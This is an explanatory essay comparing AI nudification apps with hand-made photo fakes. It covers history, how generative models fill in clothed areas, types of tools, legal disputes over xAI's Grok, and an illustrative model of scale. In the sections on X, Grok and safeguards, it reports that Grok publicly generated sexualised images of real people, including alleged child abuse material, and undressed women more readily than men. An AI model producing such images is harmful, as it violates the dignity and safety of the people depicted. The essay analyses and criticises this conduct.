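# AI nudification apps compared with manual photo editing: scale, harm and law

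## How fake nudes were made by hand and how nudification apps make them

A nudification app is a website, app or chat bot that uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed real person into a fake nude or sexual image. The user uploads a picture, often one from social media, and gets the fake back within minutes. Long before these apps existed, people made fake nudes with scissors, glue and combined negatives, and later with image-editing programs such as Photoshop. A manual fake is a fake nude made in one of these ways, without generative AI.

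People disagree about how much the apps change. Some see an old wrong done with a new tool. Others think that low cost and speed have turned it into a different problem, because cost and speed determine how many images people make and of whom. Still others think the wrong lies in the missing consent, so the tool makes no difference in principle.

Manual fakes and the output of nudification apps are both synthetic intimate images, meaning fabricated or altered nude or sexual images of a real, identifiable person, whatever the method. *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* (Dunn, 2024) uses the same scope, including Photoshop work as well as AI. Here, "the person depicted" means the real person whose likeness appears, who did not consent unless otherwise noted. Image-based sexual abuse is a wider category that covers taking, making, sharing or threatening to share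 intimate images, real or fake, without consent. For example, an Australian Senate report listed photoshopped sexual pictures with the victim's face alongside images stolen from a computer or cloud account.

"Deepfake" first meant a video in which AI had swapped one face for another, but people now use it for almost any AI fake. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists object to the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" wrongly suggests consent.

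### Manual methods

Someone making a fake nude by hand could put the victim's head on another person's naked body, or paint skin over the clothes in the original photograph.

People have long moved heads between bodies in pictures. A well-known portrait of Abraham Lincoln sets his head on the body of the Southern politician John Calhoun, and the cover of TV Guide in August 1989 showed Oprah Winfrey's head on the body of the actress Ann-Margret. Both examples come from *Photo Forensics* (Farid, 2015). Before software, people doctored photographs by combining negatives or by cutting up prints, gluing them together and painting on them, according to Gizmodo. Some soon used these techniques to make sexual fakes. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* cites an 1891 report of the arrest in Chicago of a gang that sold fake nudes of society women, and a 1905 case of blackmail with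 "indecent trick photographs". In the 1920s and 1930s, the New York Evening Graphic presented staged composites as genuine news pictures. These showed sexualised women so often that the paper was nicknamed "the Pornographic", according to Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*.

A convincing composite depends on the second photograph, which must show a naked body of about the right build, in a pose and at a camera angle that suit the head. In *Celebrity Fakes*, a lawyer's guide to the legal risks of the trade, Walters (2001) described the usual product as a star's face on a body "closely resembling the star's figure". Lighting matters as much. When a hobbyist, Steph (2009), asked an online forum how to paste a head onto another body in an ordinary, non-nude photograph so that it would look original, the first person to reply named lighting as one of the most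 important factors. Skin tone at the neck, sharpness and grain must also match, or the join shows.

Painting over the clothes keeps the real pose and background, and the maker does not have to find a photo of another body. But it takes more drawing skill, because the maker has to invent the anatomy and shade it to match the light on the face and hands.

In June 2019, Vice's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* reported that a skilled Photoshop user would need "several minutes" to turn a clothed portrait into a realistic nude. The programmer behind DeepNude, the nudification program that the article exposed, told Vice that anyone could do the same in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorial. He had an obvious motive to play down what his program added. But Farid, who had no such motive, had written four years earlier that convincing fakes once took considerable time and skill,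 and that editing software had since put them within reach of almost anyone with a computer.

The fakes that circulated suggest that many people could make a fake nude by hand but few could make a good one. In the 1990s hobbyists posted celebrity fakes to Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, and then to websites, which Walters called popular and profitable by 2001. Most of the pictures were poor. Van Wagner (2004), in *The Fake Detective*, found them more often laughable than impressive and generally "blatantly obvious", though they improved as Photoshop spread. The good ones came from a small number of people. Litro Magazine describes a subculture of dozens of "fakers", some more talented than most professional designers, who worked under pseudonyms and posted their pictures to forums for critique. In fan-fiction communities, people made "manips" by joining an actor's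 face to a porn performer's body. They then added clothes, sweat, bruises or a new background so that the picture would show the fictional character and not the actor (Popova, *Reading out of context*).

Private people were targets as well. Noelle Martin, an Australian law student, told CBS News (*Completely horrifying, dehumanizing, degrading*) that she searched for her own name at 18 and found explicit pictures in which someone had edited her face onto the bodies of adult performers. In South Korea, adding an acquaintance's face to a sexual picture became common enough to get a name, which The Korea Times (2021) translates as "acquaintance insulting". About two months before the press discovered deepfakes, Taipei Times (2017) reported that Koreans were photoshopping portraits of women they knew onto pornographic pictures. People without the skill to do this could ask someone else, but they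 had to find a person willing to do the work. The makers mainly took requests over Twitter, Tumblr and Telegram, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Is the 'Acquaintance Abuse' Crime Targeting 'Bulkkot' Park Ji-hyun*.

### Face-swaps, DeepNude and the Telegram bot

AI tools automated the two manual methods one at a time, beginning with putting one person's head on another's body. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted videos in which open-source machine-learning software had put the faces of famous actresses on the bodies of porn performers. A face-swap model learns one person's face from many pictures and redraws it in each frame of a video with the performer's expression and head position. Almost no one could have done this by hand. Vice reported that the early software still needed hundreds of images of the face and days of processing, and Ding and colleagues add that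 it required expertise and gave uneven results. A Reddit forum for the practice nonetheless grew to more than 90,000 subscribers. Vice found that its users began with celebrities and went on to former girlfriends from high school and other private citizens. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018.

DeepNude, a program for ordinary Windows and Linux computers that went on sale on June 23, 2019, automated the painting. It turned a single photograph of a clothed woman into a nude one in about 30 seconds. The free version covered its output with a watermark, and the paid version stamped the word "FAKE" in a corner, where a user could easily crop it out. The creator, who called himself Alberto, said magazine advertisements for X-ray glasses had inspired him. He had noticed that one type of AI could turn a daytime photograph into a night-time one, and reasoned that it could also turn a dressed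 person into an undressed one.

He withdrew the program within five days after a public outcry. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns against this kind of abuse, correctly warned at the time that people would keep using the copies already in circulation (AFP, *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor*, 2019). *Automating Image Abuse*, a 2020 report by Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli for the security firm Sensity, puts the number of downloads in those few days at 95,000. In July the creators sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000, and other programmers reverse-engineered the software and published improved versions.

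The same report uncovered a Telegram bot that had been running since July 11, 2019, probably on an open-source copy of DeepNude. Users sent the bot a photograph and received a nude version. The computing happened on the operator's servers, so users needed only a phone, and the basic service was free. By the end of July 2020, the bot's main channel had 45,615 members. In a poll that the operators ran there, 70% of respondents said they wanted pictures of private individuals, while 16% wanted celebrities. By contrast, nearly all deepfake videos of the time showed famous women. A limited number of the bot's pictures appeared to show minors.

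Ajder and colleagues counted 104,852 of the bot's images on two public channels and used this to estimate how many women its users had targeted. The estimate could be too high because one woman can appear in several images, but it also omits images that users kept to themselves, so the investigators thought the true number was much higher. The count also does not measure the prevalence of the abuse, meaning the share of a population that has been targeted, or has targeted others, over a stated period.

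The supply of tools grew again from 2022, because companies released powerful image models, such as Stable Diffusion, that anyone could download and run on a private computer. When people run a model themselves, no provider can refuse their requests. Developers also built websites on top of these models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports that by 2023 investigators saw the trade moving from custom work on niche forums to automated online businesses.

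### How a generative model fills in the picture

A generative model is a program that has learned from many example images which visual features usually occur together. DeepNude used a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces images, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves as the other does. Many newer models instead learn to remove random noise that is added to pictures during training. Both types learn regularities such as how an arm joins a shoulder or how shadows fall across skin when a lamp is on the left.

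A nudification app treats the clothed area of a photograph as a gap and fills it with something that fits the pose, the skin colour of the face and hands, and the direction of the light. If V is the visible part of the picture and H is the part to fill, the model has learned an approximation to P(H | V), which describes how likely different contents of the gap are given everything around it. The output is one random draw from that distribution, so a second draw from the same photograph gives a different body.

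Nudification software paints an invented body over the clothes, as the manual faker did, but it uses statistics instead of an eye for anatomy. It does not uncover anything, although many services sell themselves as "clothes removers". The light that reached the camera came off the fabric, so the photograph holds no record of the skin beneath. A scar or birthmark under the clothes will be missing from the fake, which may also show marks the person does not have. The software does pick up height, build and the outline under a tight shirt, but anyone looking at the original photograph could already see these.

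When Vice's reporters gave DeepNude a photograph of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva. It turned a cartoon character into a shapeless blob with misplaced nipples. The app's creator had trained it on more than 10,000 nude photographs of women, because those were easier to find online, so it could only fill in a woman's body.

The body in a manual composite belongs to a real person, usually a model or porn performer, who has not normally agreed to this use either. A generated body belongs to nobody in particular but derives from the training pictures. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue points out that these often show real people who neither knew of this use nor consented to it. Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material in some of the large public collections that developers use to train general image models.

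The images vary a good deal in realism. Ding and Suresh (2025) observed in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that older open-source programs often produce images that viewers can recognise as fake, and that some tools label their output as fake. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* reports that real photographs in which AI has altered only a small part have become much harder to spot.

### Kinds of tool

The model that generates an image is separate from the interface people use, and one model can generate images for many websites, apps and bots. From the user's side, the tools fall into four groups.

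| Kind of tool | What the user supplies | Where the body comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudification site, app or bot | One photograph of a clothed person | The model invents it |
| Face-swap tool | A picture of a face, and a sexual image or video | Another real person |
| General-purpose editor, video generator or chatbot | A photograph and, usually, a written request | The model invents it, if its safeguards allow |
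| Likeness file added to a downloaded model | Several pictures of one person | The model invents it, along with the rest of the scene |

A dedicated tool is a service built or marketed to produce nude or sexual images from photographs of real people. Ding and Suresh counted nearly 200 nudifying programs in 2025. Most of them need only the photograph, so a safety filter that checks the user's request for forbidden words has no text to check if the user writes nothing. The older trade in commissioned fakes also continues, with more than 1,700 paid services that make the images for customers.

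A general-purpose tool is an image editor, chatbot or model with many legitimate uses that can also produce such images if its safeguards are weak. Ding and colleagues note that journalists have found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis. xAI's chatbot Grok publicly produced similar images on the social network X. The border between the two categories depends partly on marketing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found online articles recommending face-swap tools and ordinary photo editors for undressing people, although their makers had not designed them for that. It also examined programs that the fashion industry uses to change the clothes in a picture. It left out AI companions and many AI pornography generators because these often depict invented characters and need no photograph of anyone.

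Likeness files are the least familiar of these tools. They are made with low-rank adaptation, a technique that lets a user train an existing model on something new, such as a particular person's face, from a handful of pictures and save the result as a small file that others can download. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 such files for the likenesses of real people since late 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports. The file itself need not be sexual, since it only enables the model to depict the person. Combined with a model that can generate nudity, it lets the user create fake nudes of the person in entirely new scenes, whereas a nudification app has to start from an existing photograph.

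Lawmakers can intervene at several stages. A tool ban forbids supplying or operating the software, whatever a particular user does with it. A creation offence is the crime of making the image or having someone make it, even if nobody else sees it, and a sharing offence is the crime of publishing or sending it. A removal duty requires platforms to take an image down after the person depicted reports it. A student who runs a classmate's photograph through an app and keeps the result on a phone has committed a creation offence, where the law has one, but not a sharing offence. No removal duty applies because no platform is showing the image.

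## The view that this is an old wrong done with a new tool

Some people think nudification apps have changed little, because manually edited fakes already humiliated people in public before anyone automated the work. On this view, the law should target whoever makes or spreads the picture and not restrict general-purpose software.

In May 2017 the businesswoman Diane Rwigara announced that she would run for president of Rwanda against Paul Kagame, who had led the country since 2000. Nude photographs of her appeared on social media 72 hours later, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). She told CNN (2017) that they were "fake nudes, altered in Photoshop" and one of many tactics to silence her. The ruling party denied any part in it. In July the electoral commission rejected her candidacy, saying that most of her supporters' signatures were forged and some belonged to dead people. She denied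 this. Nobody has shown that the photographs contributed to her disqualification.

The South Korean case involved many more perpetrators. In May 2010 the agency of the pop group Girls' Generation asked police to investigate fake nudes of three of its singers. Police traced 92 people, most of them teenagers. Soompi's *Girls' Generation Becomes the Next Victim of Nude Photoshopped Photos* describes them as "arrested" and says some were still in elementary school. In *Girls' Generation forgives 92 slanderous fans*, the Korean staff reporter Park writes only that police "caught" them and referred them to prosecutors. The prosecutors dropped the defamation case, largely because the three singers had sent a handwritten petition for leniency, and partly because most of the suspects were minors with no record. Two years later someone pasted the group's faces onto naked bodies, and the picture again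 spread quickly online. The agency said that whoever made the picture and those who passed it on would have to take legal responsibility, but did not mention the company that made the software.

Neither case indicates how common manual fakes were. Together they make it hard to argue that serious harm began with AI.

### From the injury to the user

If Rwigara's account is right, the argument goes, she suffered because someone published sexual pictures of her to damage her. It would have made little difference to her, or to the voters who saw them, if a model had painted the body in 30 seconds instead of a person in an hour. Image-editing software could already produce such pictures, and governments did not outlaw it. When the authorities acted at all, they pursued the people who had misused it. If the injury is the same and the earlier tools stayed lawful, consistency seems to require holding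 the user responsible for an AI fake too, and keeping general-purpose AI tools lawful.

Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches First Amendment law at Harvard, partly supports the point about precedent in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*. She says that earlier digital tools could do much of this, and that American society has not generally considered that enough to make a tool unlawful. But she adds that most people who had those tools did not want to use them this way. This weakens the precedent a good deal, because lawmakers who tolerated Photoshop never had to decide what to do about an editor that large numbers of people used for abuse. Tushnet also thinks that the extra realism of AI images seems to add to the injury people feel, which casts some doubt on the claim that the wrong is the same one.

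In January 2026, X took the position that users were responsible for illegal content made with Grok. For more than a week, Grok had been fulfilling public requests to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that the episode produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On January 3, X's Safety account announced that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. The company promised to remove illegal material, suspend accounts permanently and work with the police. It did not apologise for what Grok could do, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

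An account called DogeDesigner made the comparison with a pen that same weekend, though people often associate it with Elon Musk, who owns X. The account argued that a pen "doesn't decide what gets written" and that Grok's output likewise depends largely on the user, so it made no sense to blame Grok for inappropriate images. Musk's reply, given in the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*, was almost word for word the warning from X Safety. He put the responsibility on the user, as the post had, but did not mention the pen or say that he agreed with the comparison.

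xAI took the argument to court in July 2026, when it sued a Grok user from South Carolina for allegedly making child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. In its complaint the company called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". It wanted the user to cover its costs if his victims sued xAI, on the basis of a clause in its terms of service. It also stated that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) quotes the passage and remarks that it is quite a move to sue someone for using a tool in a way that the company itself had made possible.

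The arrests are the best evidence that users can be held responsible in practice. There was about one arrest for every 300 reports, although several reports may concern the same person and investigations take time. The arrests also involved child sexual abuse material, which is a federal crime and the area where the law is strictest. An adult whose colleague has undressed her with an app cannot expect the same official response. The police also depend on the company for evidence. In one of the lawsuits against xAI, a young woman alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. According to the suit, xAI reported him but submitted only the original photograph, then did not respond when investigators asked for the generated images and for address data that would have helped identify him. If that is true, even a system that punishes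 only users needs to place legal duties on the service.

### Satire and government power

Apart from the comparison with pens, there is an argument for restraint based on political speech. Tushnet reports that people who urge caution see sexual mockery as a common form of such speech. For example, pornography about Marie Antoinette that circulated widely before the French Revolution was also political. They do not want the law to suppress real speech or imagination, and many would have it intervene only when someone distributes an image.

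Tushnet herself calls it "extremely dangerous", especially in the current political climate, to let the government decide which image manipulations are bad. She was talking about manipulated pictures in general, such as one of a singer giving a Nazi salute that most viewers would recognise as fake. She thinks the law is easier to defend when it covers nudes. But officials also take an interest in sexual fakes of powerful people. In July 2018, Seoul police opened an investigation after a fake nude of South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, appeared on a radical feminist website.

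xAI made a version of this argument against Minnesota, which in 2026 passed the first American ban on nudification technology. The law forbids companies to let users create realistic images that show an intimate part of an identifiable person when the original photograph did not. One of xAI's examples, reported by News From The States, was an AI-generated picture that President Trump had posted of himself, the vice president, some cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The men are bare-chested, and xAI argued that their chests could count as "intimate parts". The US Justice Department filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. Minnesota's attorney general replied that the free-speech claim would probably fail. On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law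 on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The bathing-suit picture is a good objection to a loose definition, which a legislature could fix by defining the body parts more carefully, but it is a weaker objection to having such a law at all. The satirists who attacked Marie Antoinette did not need anyone to mistake their work for a photograph, and a rule limited to realistic images would still allow drawings and obvious caricature. It would restrict some satire, because some is now photorealistic. But sexual fakes can also suppress political speech, and Rwigara's case supports the rule for that reason. She was challenging a president who went on to win a reported 98.79 percent of the vote, and she said the fakes were meant to silence her.

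### Why an AI service is unlike a pen

A person writing with a pen does all of the composition. A Photoshop user does most of it, because they have to find a body, match the light and hide the join. Someone who sends a photograph to an AI service may write a few words or none, and the model generates the rest.

The company also influences what the model invents. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, describes how a developer can do this. The developer chooses the training pictures, and OpenAI removed pornography from the data for its image generator DALL-E. The developer also writes standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Grok's were public and included one not to assume that certain words for young people meant a minor. A developer can also have software reword a request before it reaches the image model, and can screen the finished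 picture. Grok already labelled some pictures as unsafe for work and hid them behind a click, and the company could have used the same detector to block them.

In Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026), Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, said that the company behind Grok creates new material, so "it's not mere instruction by the user".

A better comparison from the manual era is the faker who took commissions. In April 2017 a South Korean man sent an unidentified maker a photograph of a 20-year-old woman he knew, along with her name, age and address, and asked for a composite nude. Prosecutors charged him with inciting someone to produce an obscene picture (Supreme Court of Korea, 2023). The Supreme Court set aside his conviction, but the charge shows how prosecutors divided the roles between two people. They treated the man who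 requested the picture as the instigator and the person who made it as the producer. An AI service does the producer's part. The comparison is limited because a human faker knows what the client wants, while a program has no intentions. How much of the faker's blame falls on the company behind the service therefore depends on what it knew and what it could have prevented.

Another objection is that Photoshop leaves the finished picture on the user's computer, whereas Grok posted its pictures on X, where anyone could find them by looking through the replies on its profile. X said it would treat users as if they had uploaded the images, which is odd wording because Grok's account posted them. Many other services return the picture privately, so this objection does not apply to them.

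The comparison with older tools is weakest on refusal, because an AI company can make its product decline a request. *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (Novak, 2026) quotes complaints that Grok users sent to the US Federal Trade Commission after xAI tightened its safeguards. A user in Minnesota protested that the same starting image and requests that used to produce videos now failed every time. Since the user had changed nothing, the company's decision made the whole difference. In a test that Novak's outlet, Gizmodo, ran in August 2025, Grok also undressed women much more readily than men, a distinction that a pen does not make. xAI itself told the appeals court that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against nudified images of real people, so it cannot also call the product neutral between requests.

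Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026, alleging that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has tested this allegation yet. If the states prove it, xAI will be responsible even under the old-wrong view, which judges people by what they do with a tool and why.

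### The cost of safeguards

Defenders of general-purpose tools can reply that any safeguard also blocks lawful uses. Software can detect a bare shoulder but not whether the person shown has consented. The person asking for a nude version of a photograph may be the person in it, or an artist working with a willing model. A filter strict enough to stop most abuse will block some of these requests, and it may also block a cartoonist or a shop that wants to show swimwear on a model. Minnesota's penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use gives a company good reason to refuse any request that comes close to being unlawful.

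Safeguards do block some lawful expression, but it is unclear how much. One of the complaints Novak quotes came from a user who wanted to make fully explicit, uncensored deepfakes, which is a weak example of lawful expression being lost. Grok's rivals had more safeguards and still offered image tools to the general public. Journalists were able to get bikini pictures out of ChatGPT and Gemini, but imperfect safeguards still stop some people.

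The reply is stronger against a demand for perfect safeguards than against a demand for reasonable ones. Tushnet describes a range of possible rules. At one end, only the user is liable, which she says is how guns are treated. At the other, the toolmaker is an insurer and pays for every misuse, however hard it tried to prevent it. She considers the second an unusual way to assign liability and suggests that toolmakers may have a duty at least to make abuse difficult. She sees a danger in the United States that private plaintiffs will treat each failure as a breach, whereas European regulators tend to give credit for a good-faith effort. An American law could avoid this by stating what efforts are enough.

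### What is left without the pen

A woman whose face someone has pasted onto a stranger's body has much the same complaint as one whose photograph went through an app, so offences of making or sharing such images should cover both methods. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools exempts cases that require technical or artistic skill, according to an earlier MPR News report (2026). That exemption makes sense in a rule about what software companies may offer, because it spares ordinary editing programs. It would be perverse in a rule about who may seek a remedy, because it would give the most skilful fakers the most protection.

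Users also remain responsible. Waldman thinks that everyone involved can face criminal and civil liability and that "one does not preclude the other". X was right to warn its users, but the company can still be liable when a user is guilty.

The argument for keeping general-purpose tools lawful also holds, provided that their makers take reasonable precautions. It never applied to dedicated tools, because someone who sells software for undressing people in photographs cannot argue that customers might have used it for an unrelated purpose.

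The old-wrong view fits best when people run a model on their own computers, since no company receives the request or publishes the result. Tushnet points out that people with some computing knowledge can retrain a restrictive model on pornography, so these images will remain possible even if Grok becomes as restrictive as its rivals. In such cases the user may be the only person a prosecutor can reach.

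## The view that low cost and speed make it a different problem

Asked what was new about AI deepfakes, Rebecca Tushnet told the Harvard Gazette that sometimes "a difference in degree can be a difference in kind," and that this "might well be" such a case. People have always imagined others without their clothes, she said, but the means of producing and distributing realistic pictures used to be quite limited. Others are more certain that society faces a new problem once almost anyone can make a fake in seconds, though they accept that manual fakes could humiliate someone just as badly.

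Henry Ajder, who co-wrote the 2020 report on the Telegram bot, had been tracking deepfakes since early 2018. He told Angler (2021), in the interview *Henry Ajder*, that the ease of making them had "changed the scale of the problem" and moved it from celebrities to private individuals. In Jezebel's *Deepfake porn is getting easier and easier to make*, he recalled that users once needed good hardware and some knowledge of programming, but by 2021 they could make deepfakes by pressing a button.

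AI nudification then became a business. For *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (2025), Gibson, Butler and colleagues examined twenty nudification websites in 2024. Many paid users commissions of up to 50 percent for recruiting others, and several sold access to their software so that customers could open new sites under other brands. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Facebook and Instagram had shown British users more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools between April and July 2025. A company that sells credits earns money from every new user, whereas a hobbyist on a forum in 2001 gained little when a stranger took up faking.

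### Effort as protection

The argument assumes that the work of making a fake by hand used to protect people, whether or not a law did. In *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007), the legal scholar Surden argues more generally that physical and technological barriers protect privacy alongside the law. People put up some of these barriers deliberately, such as fences. Others, which Surden calls "latent structural constraints", exist only because something happens to be difficult. A new tool can remove a latent constraint without a legislature or anyone else deciding that it should go.

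Even the few hours of tutorials that DeepNude's creator said were enough to learn manual faking would give someone acting on an idle impulse time to get bored or have second thoughts. The alternative was to ask a faker, which meant admitting the wish to another person and often paying. Gibson and colleagues write that the expertise and expense of deepfakes "kept most people out", and that the websites have removed obstacles that may once have stopped people who were merely curious. None of the twenty sites checked that the person in the photograph had agreed. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reports that users could sign in with a Google account on 53 of the 85 sites it covered.

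Using an app still took some effort. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. The last step gave the user a chance to stop before anyone else saw the picture. When Grok answered requests publicly on X, generating the image also published it.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people decided against making a manual fake because of the effort, and those people left no record. The closest evidence comes from the anonymous forum 4chan, where one board lets users post a photograph and ask more skilled members to turn it into a sexual fake. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 16,876 such requests over 41 days and could match only 22.6 percent to a reply. The true figure is probably higher, because their face-matching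 software will have missed some replies. Users who got no reply could also try elsewhere. Still, most requests apparently failed on a board that exists to fulfil them, which suggests that having to depend on someone else limits how many fakes are made.

The same data complicate the argument. These users were still asking for help in 2026, years after the apps appeared, so skill still matters for some of what people want. The person they asked also did not always restrain them. One provider told requesters that giving the woman's name and their relationship to her would improve their chances, and requests peaked when the most active provider opened new threads.

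### A small model

A simple multiplication shows why a fall in effort could matter so much:

images made = people willing × share of them able × images each

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that 100,000 people want a fake nude of somebody enough to try to get one. If 1% of them can make one by hand, and each makes 2, they produce 2,000 images. If 90% can use an app, and each makes 20, they produce 1,800,000. The total is 900 times as large because 90 times as many people can make the images and each person makes ten times as many, even though nobody has become more willing to make them.

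| Case | People willing | Share able | Images each | Images made | Multiple of the manual total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 100,000 | 1% | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| With an app | 100,000 | 90% | 20 | 1,800,000 | 900 |
| With an app, and three times as many people willing | 300,000 | 90% | 20 | 5,400,000 | 2,700 |
| With an app, but four in five users stop after one image | 100,000 | 90% | 4.8 on average | 432,000 | 216 |
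| With an app, but every user stops after one image | 100,000 | 90% | 1 | 90,000 | 45 |

More people are probably willing to make a fake when doing so is cheaper and faster. Some people who would never spend an afternoon on a fake will spend fifteen seconds on one. Advertisements reach people who were not looking for a tool, and claims of high usage, such as the 100,000 daily users advertised by one site in Gibson and colleagues' sample, make the practice look normal. Ajder worried that public awareness campaigns might also send new users to the apps. Since the factors multiply, tripling the number of willing people triples a total that is already much larger.

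But many users may try an app once and lose interest. Fontana and colleagues' sample of public Grok conversations from February and March 2026 suggests this is common. They confirmed 1,526 cases in which Grok produced a sexualised image on request. These came from 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those who had asked it for images. About four-fifths of the 839 appeared only once, while the nine most active accounted for 20.3 percent of cases, or roughly 34 each. The average was below two cases per user. It would be higher if the sample had included every conversation, but the pattern looks much more like the row in which most users stop than the one in which everybody makes 20.

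The 1% is the least certain number in the model. If 10% of willing people could have made a fake by hand, the 900-fold increase in images shrinks to 90-fold. Manual fakers were also often enthusiasts, and if they made 20 images each instead of 2, the increase shrinks to ninefold. If app users then stop after one image, the total falls from 200,000 to 90,000, even though nine times as many people are making fakes. The model therefore cannot prove that the number of images has risen sharply, but it does show that the number of makers and the number of images can change independently, so a count of one is a poor guide to the other.

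### Four predictions

If effort really was the barrier, its removal should change who makes the images and whom they depict, as well as the total.

Ordinary acquaintances should overtake celebrities as targets. A faker who spent an evening on a picture usually wanted an audience, and strangers on a forum recognise only famous faces. When a picture is quick and almost free to make, it is worth making even if only one person will see it. Celebrities were also easier to fake with earlier AI tools, which needed many photographs of the same face. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was already seeing "ordinary people with ordinary targets" when she spoke to Murphy (2023) for *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*. About three-quarters of the requests that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan were for pictures of non-celebrities.

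That share would count against the prediction if manual fakers had received just as many requests for private people. A fair comparison requires an older forum that allowed any target. MrDeepFakes, a marketplace for sexual deepfakes that closed in 2025, is unsuitable because it allowed only celebrities as targets. South Korea's trade in "acquaintance insulting" would be a harder test of the prediction, because its customers already wanted pictures of women they knew before any app existed.

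If low cost and speed make nudification apps a different problem, more children should become perpetrators. A 13-year-old has a phone and photographs of classmates, but seldom the patience to make a convincing fake by hand or the money to commission one. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in the legal opinion *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, report that pupils commonly use nudification apps, with well-known cases in Spain, the United States and Australia. Cases alone cannot show that more children now make fakes, because teenagers already made up most of the suspects in the 2010 Girls' Generation investigation. The prediction is wrong if children make fakes at about the same rate as in the Photoshop years, or if most children who use the apps were already editing pictures by hand.

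It should also become common for one person to target many. Manual editing could take an evening per victim, which forced the faker to choose, whereas an app user can work through everyone in a class photograph. The Grok data do not yet test this prediction. Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9 percent of the conversations targeted a single person, but a user can start a new conversation for each victim. One account was responsible for 34 cases, but they may all involve the same woman. If heavy users mostly target the same person repeatedly, the apps have intensified individual obsessions and the prediction is wrong.

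Finally, if this view is right, anyone with even one photograph online is at risk, however obscure they are. In practice this applies mainly to women and girls, since nineteen of the twenty sites that Gibson and colleagues studied focused on undressing women. For them, the prediction would be wrong if most victims were still those who had posted many pictures or had a public following, after researchers accounted for how many people know them.

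This exposure can do harm before anyone makes a fake image. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that prevalence and ease of creation leave all women and girls under an "ever-present threat", and that the threat drives some out of public and online life. A woman in 2005 could reasonably assume that nobody she knew had the skill and desire to fake a nude of her. A woman who can no longer assume this may take down her photographs even though no fake of her exists, and a count of fake images would not capture that harm.

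### Whether scale changes the wrong

A critic can accept all four predictions and still deny that the problem has changed in kind, just as a thousand burglaries are still burglaries. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that sexual deepfakes extend existing practices of image-based sexual abuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* also traces the idea back to older photo montages, and says the difference is that any user can now generate such images. To the critic, that difference only increases the number of cases of the same wrong.

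The number of fakes affects what society can do about them, even though the critic is right about each individual wrong. Police, courts and schools handle cases one at a time. Suppose that a police force can investigate 500 fakes a year. With the illustrative totals above, and one complaint for every image, it could investigate a quarter of the manual fakes but only one in 3,600 of those made with the app. An offender's risk would fall from serious to almost nothing, and people held back only by the fear of being caught would become willing to make fakes too. The rise in numbers would then lead to a further rise, which a few scattered cases would not do.

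Low cost and speed also make it harder to keep a fake offline. When a fake took an evening to make, reporting it could take the person depicted less effort than replacing it took the maker. Now the maker can keep producing fakes for longer than the victim can keep reporting them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) identifies repeated fabrication at low cost as the distinctive risk of generative AI. It notes that someone can regenerate or alter the picture after a platform has removed it, and that victims may have to prove each time that it is false.

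There is little direct evidence that institutions have failed because of the volume. Galperin said in 2023 that victims struggled to get the police to investigate or to find money for a lawsuit, but weak laws or indifferent officers would lead to the same complaint. Figures showing that police solved a smaller share of cases as reports rose, under the same law, would be much better evidence. If the share held steady, this reply to the critic would be much weaker.

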